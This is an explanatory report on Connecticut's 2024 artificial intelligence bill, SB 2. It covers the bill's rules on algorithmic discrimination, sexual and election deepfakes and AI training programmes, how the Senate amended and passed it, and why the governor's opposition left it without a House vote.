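# Connecticut's 2024 artificial intelligence bill (SB 2): what it required, how the Senate passed it and why the House never voted

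## Where the bill came from, and its provisions on deepfakes and job training (2023 to March 2024)

Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence", came before the Connecticut legislature in 2024. It would have required private companies to guard against discrimination when using artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or an insurance policy. No US state had a general law of that kind at the time. The bill would also have made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings, made or altered with AI, of real people doing or saying things they did not), and it included many programmes to train people to use AI. The Senate passed it by 24 votes to 12 on 24 April 2024. The governor said he would veto it, the House never voted, and the bill died when the session ended on 8 May.

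James Maroney, a Democratic senator from Milford, wrote the bill. He was Senate chair of the General Law Committee, a joint House and Senate committee that handles consumer protection. Governor Ned Lamont and House Speaker Matt Ritter were also Democrats, so the disagreement over the bill was largely within one party.

In even-numbered years the Connecticut legislature sits for only about three months, and in 2024 it sat from 7 February to 8 May. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the last night has to start again the next year. In the House, the Speaker decides which bills to call for debate and a vote, and so can end a bill's chances without anyone voting against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2* (2024) asked the House not to take the bill up. If a bill passes both chambers, the governor can veto it, and overriding the veto takes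 two-thirds of each chamber, or 24 of 36 senators and 101 of 151 representatives.

Senate leaders give the lowest numbers to the bills they most want to pass. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *General Law Committee Sends Artificial Intelligence, Consumer Protection Bills to Senate Floor* (2024) named SB 2 and SB 3, a consumer protection bill, as caucus priorities. Twenty-one senators put their names to the February draft of SB 2, including the Senate's president, Martin Looney, and its majority leader, Bob Duff.

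### The 2023 law and the AI Working Group

Connecticut had started by regulating the use of AI in its own agencies. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a briefing by the legislature's research office, summarises the 2023 law, Public Act 23-16. The law required the executive and judicial branches to list once a year every AI system they used, to assess a system's impact before they started using it, and to publish policies on how they bought and used such systems. For executive agencies, the list had to record whether a system made decisions independently or only informed them. From February 2024 the Department of Administrative Services, which runs the state's technology, also had to check that no agency's system led to unlawful discrimination. SB 2 would have extended many similar requirements to private companies.

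The 2023 law also set up an AI Working Group, led by Maroney, to recommend rules for the state's own use of AI and for private companies' use of it. The group started from the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a non-binding White House document from 2022. It included people from technology companies, other businesses, universities and government, and delivered its final report in February 2024. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which followed the meetings, everyone in the group agreed that the state needed to spend more on training workers and equipping teachers.

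CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) reports that the Working Group reached no consensus on rules for the private sector. CBIA is the state's main business lobby and opposed those rules, so it had a motive to stress the point. Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, was also a lobbyist, but he had sat on the Working Group, and he told legislators that the bill's business sections went far beyond what the group had recommended. The Connecticut Nurses Association's *Legislative Update* (2024), however, described the bill as largely reflecting the group's recommendations. Both descriptions can be right, because the training programmes came more or less directly from the Working Group, while the rules for companies did not.

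Those rules came more from a multi-state group of legislators with whom Maroney drafted. A shared draft was one way to keep a company that sells the same hiring software in every state from having to comply with a different definition of "high-risk AI" in each. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats, Business Leaders, Students Advocate For Senate Bill 2's Advances* (2024), Maroney later said that he had been looking at unequal effects of algorithms "through state and national task forces". In 2024, Colorado passed a law that the Connecticut legislature's research office called similar to SB 2.

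### What the bill contained

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) changed a good deal between February and March. The draft that the committee took to its public hearing had 17 sections. The version it approved on 12 March, under the same title, had 30 sections and ran to 58 pages.

Sections 1 to 9 of the committee version placed duties on companies that build or use AI systems. Sections 10 to 15 gave the state's human rights commission a role in enforcing them. The remaining sections covered deepfakes, job training and the state's own use of AI. These drew far less argument, and even Lamont favoured rules on deepfakes.

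### Sexual deepfakes

Connecticut already punished people who shared real intimate photographs of others without consent. The February draft extended that law by adding the term "synthetic image". CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology and communications firms that had many objections to the rest of the bill, called this approach a model for other states.

The shortcut had a problem because the existing law requires a prosecutor to show that the person who shared the image knew that the victim "understood that the image would not be so disseminated". This requirement suits a photograph that one partner entrusted to another much better than a fabricated image, which the victim may never have known existed. The committee version dropped the requirement and created a separate crime, unlawful dissemination of a synthetic intimate image.

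To convict someone of it, a prosecutor would have had to prove several things:

- The person intentionally shared an image or film that a computer had generated at least in part.
- It showed another person's genitals, pubic area or buttocks, or a woman's breast, without a fully opaque covering, or showed another person having sexual intercourse.
- The fake was "virtually indistinguishable" from a real depiction, which would seem to leave out cartoons and crude montages.
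- The person shown had not consented to the sharing and suffered harm from it.

The committee version borrowed the existing law's broad definition of harm, which includes ridicule, financial injury and serious emotional distress. The harm element would therefore probably not have been hard to prove in most cases.

Sharing such an image with one person was a class A misdemeanour, which in Connecticut carries up to 364 days in jail. Sending it to more than one person over the internet or a phone network was a class D felony, which carries up to five years in prison. The crime did not cover images in which nobody could clearly identify the victim, images whose release served the public interest, or people who did not know the victim had not consented. It also exempted images that resulted from voluntary exposure in a public place or a commercial setting, although that exception is hard to apply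 to pictures of things that never happened. Online platforms were not liable for what their users posted.

Supporters emphasized this part of the bill. At a press event in April, Naja Bennett of LiveGirl, a Connecticut nonprofit for young women, said 96% of deepfake videos were pornography and nearly all of them involved women and girls. The 96% figure matches a count the company Deeptrace published in 2019, so it was already old, but nobody in the debate seems to have disputed her general point.

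### Election deepfakes

The election provision covered "deceptive media," which it defined as images, audio or video, made at least partly with AI, that show a person saying or doing something they did not and that would fool a reasonable viewer or listener. The person shown did not have to be a candidate. The ban applied to municipal, state and federal races and covered both distributing such material and agreeing to distribute it.

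A distributor would have broken the law only if they knew the depiction was false and intended both to hurt a candidate and to change people's votes by deceiving them. Those effects also had to be reasonably foreseeable.

The bill allowed the material if it carried a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay legible on screen throughout. In audio, it had to come at the beginning and the end. Recordings longer than two minutes also had to repeat it every two minutes. Anyone who made the fake by editing an existing recording also had to point to the original. The committee added an exemption for parody and satire to the February draft.

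A first offence was a class C misdemeanour (up to three months in jail), and another within five years of a conviction was a class D felony. The attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a group representing voters could also ask a court for a permanent order against the distributor, if they proved their case by "clear and convincing evidence". The February draft had forbidden courts to issue temporary orders while a case was pending. The committee removed that ban, and I think most election lawyers would agree with the change, because a ruling after the vote does little to help the candidate.

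The committee also changed the period of the ban, and the result looks like a mistake. The February draft covered the 90 days before an election or primary, while the committee version covered the 90 days "immediately preceding the availability of overseas ballots". Presumably the committee wanted to protect voters abroad, who vote early. But federal law requires states to send those ballots at least 45 days before a federal election. Read literally, the ban for the November 2024 election would have run from late June to late September, leaving the last six weeks of the campaign uncovered.

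### Training, computing and the state's own use of AI

The most publicised programme was an online school, called the "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" in the February draft and the "Connecticut Citizens Academy" in the committee version. The board that runs the state's public colleges was to set it up at Charter Oak State College by July 2025. It would offer online courses on AI and its responsible use, with certificates and badges for people who finished them. By the same date, the community colleges were to offer certificates in prompt engineering (writing instructions that get a generative AI system to produce what the user wants), AI marketing for small businesses and AI for small business operations. The state's workforce office was to add AI to its existing job training.

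The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated that the academy would cost about $50,000 a year, that the certificates would have a one-time cost of less than $50,000, and that adding AI to job training would cost nothing extra. By comparison, the office expected the attorney general to need up to seven more staff to enforce the rules for companies, at about $0.9 million a year.

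Broadband outreach, at $137,125 a year, was meant to get more people in underserved communities online. Raymond and Casey (2024) reported in *Joint Testimony of Mark Raymond and Doug Casey* that service was available almost everywhere in Connecticut but that only about three-quarters of households paid for it. Raymond was the state's chief information officer, and Casey ran its commission for educational technology. They asked the committee to tie the outreach to the state's existing digital equity plan, and the committee did so.

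The February draft would also have required the economic development department to set up a "confidential computing cluster" with the University of Connecticut. Confidential computing processes data in protected hardware so that even the operator of the machines cannot read it. The committee version replaced the cluster with a research collaborative among health care providers, using methods that protect patients' privacy. CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024) lists the cluster among the surviving provisions, but it is not in the text. The committee version kept a plan to offer high-performance computing to businesses and researchers.

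Two grant programmes also appeared in March. One offered up to $20,000 for pilot studies on using AI to reduce health inequities, and the other up to $75,000 for pilots in places such as hospitals, schools and fire departments. The fiscal office expected staff for each programme to cost $187,156 a year.

The bill also required each state agency to study, in consultation with its employees' unions, how generative AI could make its work more efficient. Agencies had to send the results, along with any pilot projects they wanted to run, to the Department of Administrative Services by January 2025. Pilots had to measure whether AI improved residents' access to services and helped employees do their jobs. The department could reject a project that failed its discrimination check. It also had to offer employees yearly training on generative AI, including how to spot fabricated or biased output.

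The advisory council's purpose changed almost completely between the February draft and the committee version. In the draft, the council was to advise on the ethical use of AI in government and on a Connecticut "AI bill of rights", with the General Law Committee's two chairs in charge. In the committee version, it was to keep Connecticut's definitions consistent with other states' laws, recommend legislation to make the state a leader in AI innovation and help attract technology businesses. The economic development commissioner and the head of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering would chair it. Four of its 13 voting seats went to industry and one to a public employees' union, but none was reserved for a consumer or civil rights group.

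### The February hearing and the committee vote

At the public hearing on 29 February, the organised groups opposing the bill objected almost entirely to its rules for companies. Wyatt Bosworth of the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) warned that the bill "could chill AI innovation in our state", but CBIA strongly supported the training sections. The State Privacy & Security Coalition, another industry group, wanted the bill to follow the Working Group's recommendations more closely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked for narrower definitions and for liability only where someone intentionally deceives, harms or breaks the law.

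The hospital association wanted health care exempted from the regulatory sections because federal agencies already regulate medical software. It also argued that the bill in effect gave the attorney general "pre-approval powers" over new technology. That overstates the draft, which let the attorney general demand documents on high-risk systems when they were relevant to an investigation but did not require companies to get permission first. The committee granted part of the hospitals' request by exempting systems that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved.

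The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, praised the bill's ambition but thought it was too weak, because companies could escape it by, for instance, having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. It wanted independent audits and a right to opt out of automated decisions. It also advised the committee to work on the text for some more months, and if necessary leave the bill for the 2025 session, rather than pass a law that confused existing civil rights protections. TechNet, which found the bill too strict, also asked the committee to hold the business sections until the next session, so that federal work on AI standards could continue.

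On 12 March the committee approved the rewritten bill by 22 votes to 0, with one member absent, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00002* (2024). Maroney said that AI deepfakes meant to harm people and "sow discord" made rules "a timely need". The unanimous vote did not necessarily show strong support from both parties, because a committee vote does not bind anyone on the floor, and members who liked the training programmes could vote to keep the bill moving while they waited for changes to the rest. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 2 April, with five weeks of the session left.

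## What the bill required of companies, and how it was narrowed (March to 24 April 2024)

The committee version of SB 2 would have required companies to look for discrimination in the AI systems they sold or used for important decisions, keep records of what they found, and tell people when such a system was being used to help judge them. Most of these duties would have begun on 1 July 2025. This version would not have banned any AI system.

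### Which systems the bill covered

The committee's text, printed as File 188, defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait. The traits were age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status, plus any others that Connecticut law protects.

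The word "impact" made the definition broad. It would have covered a hiring system that never sees an applicant's race but still rejects far more applicants of one race, for instance because it scores people partly by where they live. The word "unjustified" narrowed the definition, but the bill did not define that word. Scherer (2024), in *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2*, objected to the same word in the February draft and wanted the bill to use Connecticut's existing definition of unlawful discrimination instead. This criticism seems fair. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a test that screens out more of one group by showing that the test is job related and that the business needs it, but the bill did not specify whether "unjustified" meant the same thing.

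The bill did not count it as algorithmic discrimination when a company ran a system solely to test it for bias, or used AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Without the testing exception, a company might have broken the law by checking a suspect system for bias. Private clubs were also exempt.

A consequential decision was one with a material legal effect, or a similarly significant one, on a consumer's access to any of the following, or on its cost or terms:

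- a job, a place in education or housing
- a loan or other financial service, or insurance
- health care or legal services
- essential goods and services, including government services
- a criminal justice remedy

"Consumer" meant any Connecticut resident, so it included job applicants and tenants. Someone who lived in Massachusetts and applied for a job in Hartford would not have counted.

The bill classed an AI system as high-risk if a company had specifically developed and marketed it, or deliberately and substantially modified it, to make a consequential decision or be a "controlling factor" in one. Read literally, this left out an employer who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, because nobody had developed or marketed the chatbot for hiring.

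The "controlling factor" test had another weakness, which Scherer called a catch-22. A company that decided its software was not a controlling factor did not have to disclose that it used the software, so applicants and regulators would not know there was a decision to challenge. Scherer pointed to New York City's law on AI in hiring, which has a similar limit. Researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had found few companies there carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it required. That finding supports Scherer's concern but does not prove it, since some of the companies that disclosed nothing may have been ignoring the law.

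### What developers had to do

From July 2025, the bill required every developer to take reasonable care to guard consumers against algorithmic discrimination, wherever the developer knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. "Developer" included makers of general-purpose models and of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), so on its face this duty extended well beyond high-risk systems. Deployers had a matching duty, but only for high-risk systems.

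The bill required developers to provide documentation with any high-risk system they supplied to a deployer. The documentation had to describe the system's intended uses and outputs, its limitations and known discrimination risks, the type of training data, how the developer had checked that data for bias, how well the system performed in tests, and what the developer had done to reduce the risks. As far as feasible, the developer also had to provide whatever the deployer needed to assess the system. Developers could provide this information in model cards and dataset cards, which are short standard summaries of a model or its data.

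Each developer had to post a public statement listing the types of high-risk system it offered and explaining how it managed discrimination risks. If the developer learned from its own testing or a deployer's credible report that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general, the consumer protection commissioner and every deployer it knew of.

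### What deployers had to do

Deployers of high-risk systems also owed reasonable care, and they had more paperwork. Before using such a system, a deployer needed a risk management programme that set out how it would identify, document and eliminate discrimination risks, and who would do the work. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data, so a small shop had to do less than a large insurer.

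The deployer, or a contractor, then had to write an impact assessment. It had to include:

- the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any foreseeable discrimination risks, and the steps taken to eliminate them
- the kinds of data that went into the system, and its outputs
- the kinds of data the deployer had used to customise it, if any
- the measures used to judge its performance, and its known limitations
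- what the deployer told consumers about it
- how the deployer monitored it and handled problems

One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a deployer could use an assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar. After a substantial modification to a system, the deployer had 90 days to write a new assessment. The deployer had to keep the records for at least three years after it last deployed the system.

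The bill also required deployers to review each system for discrimination at least once a year. Before or when they used a system on someone, they had to tell that person, explain in plain language what the system was for and what part humans played, and give contact details. Like developers, deployers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, they had 90 days to notify the state.

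Scherer complained that the February draft did not require companies to fix the risks they found, and proposed banning them from deploying a system until they had dealt with its risks. The committee did not add the ban. Still, a company that recorded a serious risk and then ignored it would have had trouble claiming it had used reasonable care.

### How the state would have enforced it

The bill made reasonable care easier to show through a rebuttable presumption. If a company had met the listed duties, a court would assume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. This gave companies a strong reason to do the assessments and some idea of when they had done enough. Scherer wanted the presumption deleted, arguing that existing discrimination law has its own burdens of proof and that an easier standard for software would suggest that discrimination by a machine was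 more acceptable.

The bill also gave companies time to correct violations. Until 30 June 2026, before suing over a fixable violation, the state had to notify the company and wait 60 days. After that date, officials could decide whether to offer this chance, based on factors such as the company's size and the likely harm to the public.

The affirmative defence covered violations that a company found itself. To use it, a company had to prove that it followed the NIST framework or an equivalent, encouraged feedback, and had discovered the problem through that feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It then had to fix the problem within 60 days and give the state evidence that it had mitigated any harm. The 60-day cure after a notice did not require a company to show that it had mitigated harm, which gives some support to Scherer's complaint that a right to cure leaves the victim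 without a remedy.

Violations counted as unfair trade practices, but the bill barred private lawsuits over them. The committee had, however, given a role to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which handles discrimination complaints in Connecticut. According to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), individuals could have complained about a deployer to the commission, which could have treated a breach of the AI rules as a discriminatory act. CBIA called this a "back-door private right of action". Scherer had asked for much the same thing in February, arguing that the attorney general's office had no special expertise in discrimination and that lawsuits by victims were the best way to hold companies to account.

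### General-purpose models and labels

From January 2026, the bill would have required developers of general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT) to document how they trained and tested a model, along with its evaluation results, architecture and number of parameters. They would also have had to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies building on it, adopt a policy on respecting copyright, and publish a detailed summary of its training content. These duties closely resembled those in the European Union's AI Act. Developers who released a model under an open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, would generally have been exempt.

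Any company whose AI system dealt directly with consumers had to make sure the system disclosed that it was AI, unless that was obvious. Developers of generative systems had to mark the output so that software and people could recognise it as synthetic. Deployers also had to tell consumers that the output was synthetic, with lighter rules for art and satire and an exemption for news-type text that a human editor had reviewed and taken responsibility for.

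### What the Senate amendments changed

The Senate adopted amendment A on 17 April and amendment B on 24 April, the day it passed the bill, according to the Connecticut General Assembly. The main account of amendment A comes from CBIA, which opposed the bill. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) summarises the final text section by section for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank that welcomed the bill. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on the exemption for small employers.

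Sources also conflict about the start date. CBIA reported that amendment A moved enforcement of the high-risk rules to 1 October 2025. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Adventure*, an article from a firm that tracks state bills, gives 1 July 2025 for many of the duties and describes this as a delay from October 2024, but that was only when the sections would formally have taken effect. The committee version already gave companies until July 2025. Rice gives 1 February 2026, and the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) also has the duties beginning in 2026. Most likely, amendment A set the October date and amendment B replaced it with February. With a February start, the guaranteed right to cure would have lasted five months instead of a year, because it still ended on 30 June 2026.

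The most important change of wording broadened the bill by replacing "controlling factor" with "substantial factor". In the Senate version, a system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, meaning that it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". This was close to what Scherer had wanted. A company could no longer avoid the requirements by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendations, and it no longer mattered whether anyone had marketed the software for making such decisions. CBIA was still describing the test as "controlling factor" after amendment A, so the change probably came with amendment B, although MultiState lists only a "clarification" of "substantial factor".

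Amendment A also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Amendment B added a right to know the reasons for the decision and a chance to correct wrong data. Companies covered by Connecticut's Data Privacy Act also had to tell people about their right under that act to opt out of profiling for fully automated decisions. That requirement would have done little for job applicants, because the act does not apply to data that employers collect from applicants and use for hiring.

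Most of the other changes favoured companies. Amendment A left enforcement to the attorney general alone, removing the Department of Consumer Protection's role and the human rights commission's new one. FPF's *Setting the Stage* notes that the commission would have kept its existing powers over discrimination, and that the attorney general could not have sued over conduct the commission was already pursuing. Amendment B limited the presumption and the affirmative defence to cases brought by the attorney general, which largely answered Scherer's worry that these provisions would weaken older civil rights law.

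Amendment A also relaxed the duty to report discrimination to the state. A company would have had to report only if it discovered that a system had discriminated, and no longer if it was just reasonably likely that the system had. A company with worrying statistics but no confirmed case would therefore not have had to report them.

Amendments A and B narrowed the bill. Amendment A replaced "essential goods and services" in the list of consequential decisions with utilities such as electricity and water, and amendment B dropped utilities. Amendment A also required only developers to label synthetic content. Amendment B exempted anti-fraud and cybersecurity software, some consumer chatbots, and banks that complied with banking regulations. It also deleted the duties on general-purpose models and set up a working group to recommend rules for them. The bill still required AI systems to identify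 themselves to consumers.

Amendment B also cut some of the bill's less disputed parts. According to MultiState, it removed the grant programmes, the advisory council, training for state employees and the agencies' studies of generative AI. The Senate Democrats' statement on the day of the vote still listed those studies among the bill's benefits.

### Two employers and a rejected applicant

Suppose a firm with 60 full-time employees and a firm with 30 buy the same hiring software. The software scores applicants, and a manager at each firm interviews the ten with the highest scores. Both firms reject a woman from New Haven who scores badly. Under the bill, the score would have been a substantial factor in the decision because it could change who got an interview, so both firms would have been deployers of a high-risk system.

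The 60-person firm would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, which Rice describes as annual. It would have depended on the vendor's documentation for much of the assessment. It would also have had to publish a statement about its use of the software and tell the applicant before using it on her. After rejecting her, it would have had to give the main reason, how far the AI contributed, what data the software had processed and where the data came from. She could have corrected an error, such as a missing qualification, and appealed.

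The 30-person firm could have skipped the risk management programme and the impact assessment, because the Senate version excused deployers that had fewer than 50 full-time employees and did not use their own data to train the system. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) describes a much broader exemption that would have freed such a firm from all reporting and notification duties and from enforcement. Rice, who cites the subsection, says small deployers would still have owed reasonable care and the consumer notices and rights. Rice is more likely to be right, since the summary separates the duties the exemption removed from those it left in place. If so, the applicant could have demanded the same explanation and appeal from both firms.

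Neither firm would have broken the law merely by turning her down. If the software marked down older applicants for no good reason, each firm would have broken the law only if it had failed to take reasonable care against a risk it could have foreseen. She could not have sued under the bill, but she could have complained to the attorney general, or brought an ordinary age discrimination complaint to the human rights commission.

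CBIA doubted that firms like the smaller one could use the exemption, because the bill did not define "training". It argued that hiring software would need fine-tuning with the employer's own data, so the employer would presumably lose its exemption. Some hiring software does need this, but not all. In the usual technical sense, training changes the model, so an employer who enters a job description and CVs into finished software has not trained anything. There was also a reason to treat customised systems differently, since a model trained on a firm's past hires can learn the firm's past prejudices.

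The missing definition still left a gap, which a sentence in the bill's definitions could have closed. Some vendors use customers' data to improve their products, and a small employer might not know whether its vendor did this or whether the bill would count it as the employer's own training.

CBIA complained more broadly that small and medium-sized employers who bought software "off-the-shelf" would face duties designed for people who understood it. The 60-person firm would not have been exempt, and it probably had no data scientist. The vendor's documentation would have helped, but the firm would still have had to judge whether its use of the software created a risk and explain the results to everyone it rejected.

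### Objections that the bill was too weak

In *Connecticut's landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, Consumer Reports welcomed the basic requirements but asked for stronger ones. It wanted companies to tell people, before using AI on them, which personal information the system considered and why it was relevant. Rice's summary includes the sources of personal data and a description of how the system assessed information, so the disagreement may have been mostly about relevance and detail.

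It also called for independent third parties to carry out the impact assessments. Scherer had asked the committee for the same thing, citing vendors that had published misleading assessments of their own products, in some cases after giving an outside reviewer only part of the data. The Senate version still let companies assess themselves. An outside audit would have been more credible but harder for a firm with 60 employees to afford.

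The exception for confidential information looks harder to defend. The committee version let companies withhold trade secrets, which Connecticut law defines, and "other confidential or proprietary information", which the bill did not define. Consumer Reports warned that companies could use that phrase to hide ordinary business information. For example, a vendor could have called its bias test results proprietary and left an employer to write an impact assessment without them.

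Consumer Reports' last objection was that companies might expect the attorney general to enforce the law so rarely that they could ignore it. The fiscal note on the committee version, which the General Assembly received on 2 April, estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Consumer Protection $252,000 in the second year, on top of the attorney general's costs. Amendment A removed the department's enforcement role, so the attorney general's new staff would have had to police every developer and deployer in the state.

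## The Senate vote, the governor's objections and the House's refusal to vote (17 April to 8 May 2024)

The Senate adopted amendment A on 17 April, then sent SB 2 to the Judiciary Committee without voting on the bill. The Connecticut Nurses Association told its members that the bill's provisions on violations had triggered the referral. Maroney indicated that the text was still a work in progress.

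According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, House Speaker Matt Ritter warned Maroney the next day that he was unlikely to call the bill for a House vote unless Maroney dealt with the Lamont administration's concerns about its first seven sections. Those sections set out the duties of companies that built or used high-risk AI, so Ritter was in effect asking Maroney to renegotiate the core of the bill with the governor.

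Maroney offered a compromise at a press conference with the Senate's leaders on 22 April. He agreed with critics that it might be "too soon" to regulate how developers built general-purpose models. News From The States' *CT AI bill would set standards, but Lamont remains wary* reports that he had removed this part of the bill, which had caused "the most angst" among the large companies he had spoken to.

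The concession did not win over the governor. Lamont's spokeswoman, Julia Bergman, said he was still worried about a fast-moving field and did not want to "stymie innovation". The change mostly helped the largest AI developers by removing a burden from them, but Lamont was worried about start-ups and about Connecticut acting alone.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill the same day by 29 votes to 6, with two members absent. The committee's Senate chair, Gary Winfield, said that people had talked a lot about innovation and too little about AI's ability to "invent new ways to discriminate". The Connecticut General Assembly's roll call shows that two Republican senators, John Kissel and Stephen Harding, voted yes, but both voted no on the Senate floor two days later.

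### The Senate debate on 24 April

The Senate took up the bill at about 3:45 on Wednesday afternoon and debated it for more than four hours. It adopted amendment B 24 to 11 and then passed the bill 24 to 12, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. Connecticut Public called the vote a surprise and "an unusually public break" with Lamont. The Senate may have hurried because Maroney, Looney and Duff were flying to California the next morning for a conference on AI legislation, and the Senate would not meet again until the following Tuesday, with about a week of the session left.

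Supporters argued mainly that AI was already doing harm. Winfield said that society had bias built into it and that "AI picks up on it". Saud Anwar, a Democrat and physician, said that insurers were already using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second and that it would be "malpractice" for the legislature to do nothing.

SB 2 would have addressed only part of Anwar's example. It would have given a patient the reasons for a denial and a chance to appeal, but it would not have stopped an insurer from denying claims in a second, or from denying them wrongly, as long as the errors did not disproportionately affect people with a protected trait. The same is true of a story Senator Norm Needleman told at the Monday press conference, which the Connecticut Senate Democrats published. Needleman's credit score had dropped because he used his cards heavily, and an employee told him the algorithm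 was "my supervisor". His story is a good argument for letting people appeal to a human, but it isn't an example of discrimination.

Maroney later gave two examples that were closer to the bill's purpose. *CT Democrats to make new push for AI reform* (Cross, 2024) describes both. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $325,000 in 2023 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. In Connecticut, a disabled man allegedly could not move into his mother's apartment in 2016 because tenant-screening software had flagged a shoplifting charge that was later dropped. His case was still before a federal court at the end of 2024.

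Opponents could also have cited the iTutorGroup case, because a federal agency had won that money under existing law. But a fixed age limit is about the easiest kind of algorithmic discrimination to find. A system that marks people down based on a combination of postcode, work history and word choice is much harder to catch from outside, and SB 2's duty to test for discrimination would have mattered most for systems like that.

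The Republicans who spoke generally objected to how fast the bill was moving and the burden it would impose. Harding, the Senate minority leader, feared "unintended consequences" and thought senators were rushing the most complicated bill of the session. Lisa Seminara asked whether it was "still a work in progress", as Maroney had described it a week earlier. Tony Hwang, who had served on the AI Working Group, said he wanted to support the bill but was not comfortable voting for it when he was unsure how it would affect people. He pointed out that Connecticut had taken several years to write its data privacy law and had used that time to bring in the people who objected.

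The complaint about speed had some merit. Maroney had promised a new draft for Monday or Tuesday, so senators had two days at most to read the final wording, and amendment B changed the test for which systems counted as high-risk. Looney replied that "refinements" and "alterations" would come later. That was a reasonable answer, because the Senate version's main duties would not have begun until February 2026, and the legislature had a full session in 2025 to correct mistakes. But businesses would have had to start preparing for rules that might change.

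ArcaMax's *Connecticut Senate approves bill to regulate artificial intelligence and criminalize 'deepfake' pornography* quotes Hwang on the burden for businesses. He said a mistake here was "life or death" for many of them, since they might leave the state or break the law by accident and fail. He also thought it "dangerous" to give the attorney general, an elected official, so much power. Kissel called on Lamont to veto the bill. He imagined a "nanny state" questioning every business with 50 or more employees about its software and making it report to the government.

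Kissel exaggerated, because a business that did not use AI for important decisions about people would have had almost no obligations, and one that did would have had to report only confirmed discrimination. Hwang's fear of accidental violations was more reasonable, although the right to cure violations and the reasonable-care standard would have protected many careful companies.

### Which companies were for and against

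The technology industry was divided on the bill. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) opposed it throughout. Douglas Johnson, a CTA vice president, said about 80% of its roughly 1,300 member companies were small or medium-sized and wanted one national policy. He noted that four federal agencies had already claimed authority over discrimination by AI. He still opposed the bill after the section on general-purpose models was dropped.

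Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said on the day of the vote that Google had moved from opposed to neutral. Google, which builds general-purpose models, may have moved because of the deleted section, but it could have had other reasons. Large companies can usually afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so support from Microsoft and IBM did little to address the governor's worry about start-ups.

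Within days of the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent Ritter a letter asking him to hold the bill for further study. The Chamber wrote that nearly a quarter of small businesses in the United States were already using AI to increase profits, and that many feared the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws. Both points came from its own 2023 survey of small businesses. These findings make it plausible that legal worries slow the use of AI, but they don't show how much SB 2 would have added to those worries. The Chamber proposed no changes to the bill's text in the letter, and with about a week left in the session there was hardly time for the study it wanted, so holding the bill would in practice have meant letting it die.

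### The governor's case

Lamont's office had only hinted at a veto until the last days of the session, when he told reporters that he would veto the bill if it reached him. In *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*, Lazzaro (2024) quotes at length from Lamont's interview with CT Insider, a Connecticut news site. Lamont gave several reasons for opposing the bill, some stronger than others.

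The governor first objected that he was "not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing", and he did not want Connecticut to be the first. Bergman had said that he would prefer federal rules or a joint effort by several states. Looney replied that expecting Congress to act was like asking "a huge stone formation" to get up and dance. Johnson pointed to interest in AI from both parties in Congress, but Looney's argument was stronger, because that interest did not mean Congress was close to passing a law.

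The worry about 50 different laws was harder to answer. Maroney could point to the shared draft that he had worked on for a year with legislators of both parties from Colorado, Texas, Alaska, Georgia and Virginia (Newsday, 2024). But the draft would help only if other states passed it, which a few legislators could not promise. According to CBIA, only Colorado and California had introduced similar bills by late April, and no other state in the Northeast was close to doing so.

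Lamont also said he had suggested that Connecticut "take the lead, together" with all the other governors, and that if Washington would not act, the states should do it "as a collective". Maroney's network of legislators was not quite what he was asking for, since governors can do things that legislators cannot, such as sign bills. But Lamont named no group of governors working on a text, while the legislators had a text ready. By the autumn, Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations* reported, Maroney's group had members from all but three states. Lamont's spokeswoman said his position had not changed.

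States can avoid all waiting for one another by passing laws that take effect only once enough others have passed similar ones. CBIA reported that businesses and economic development leaders had argued for such a condition, tied to the surrounding states, but that the bill did not include it. The condition would have met Lamont's objection to going first, but it might also have delayed the law for many years, which is presumably why Maroney's side did not adopt it.

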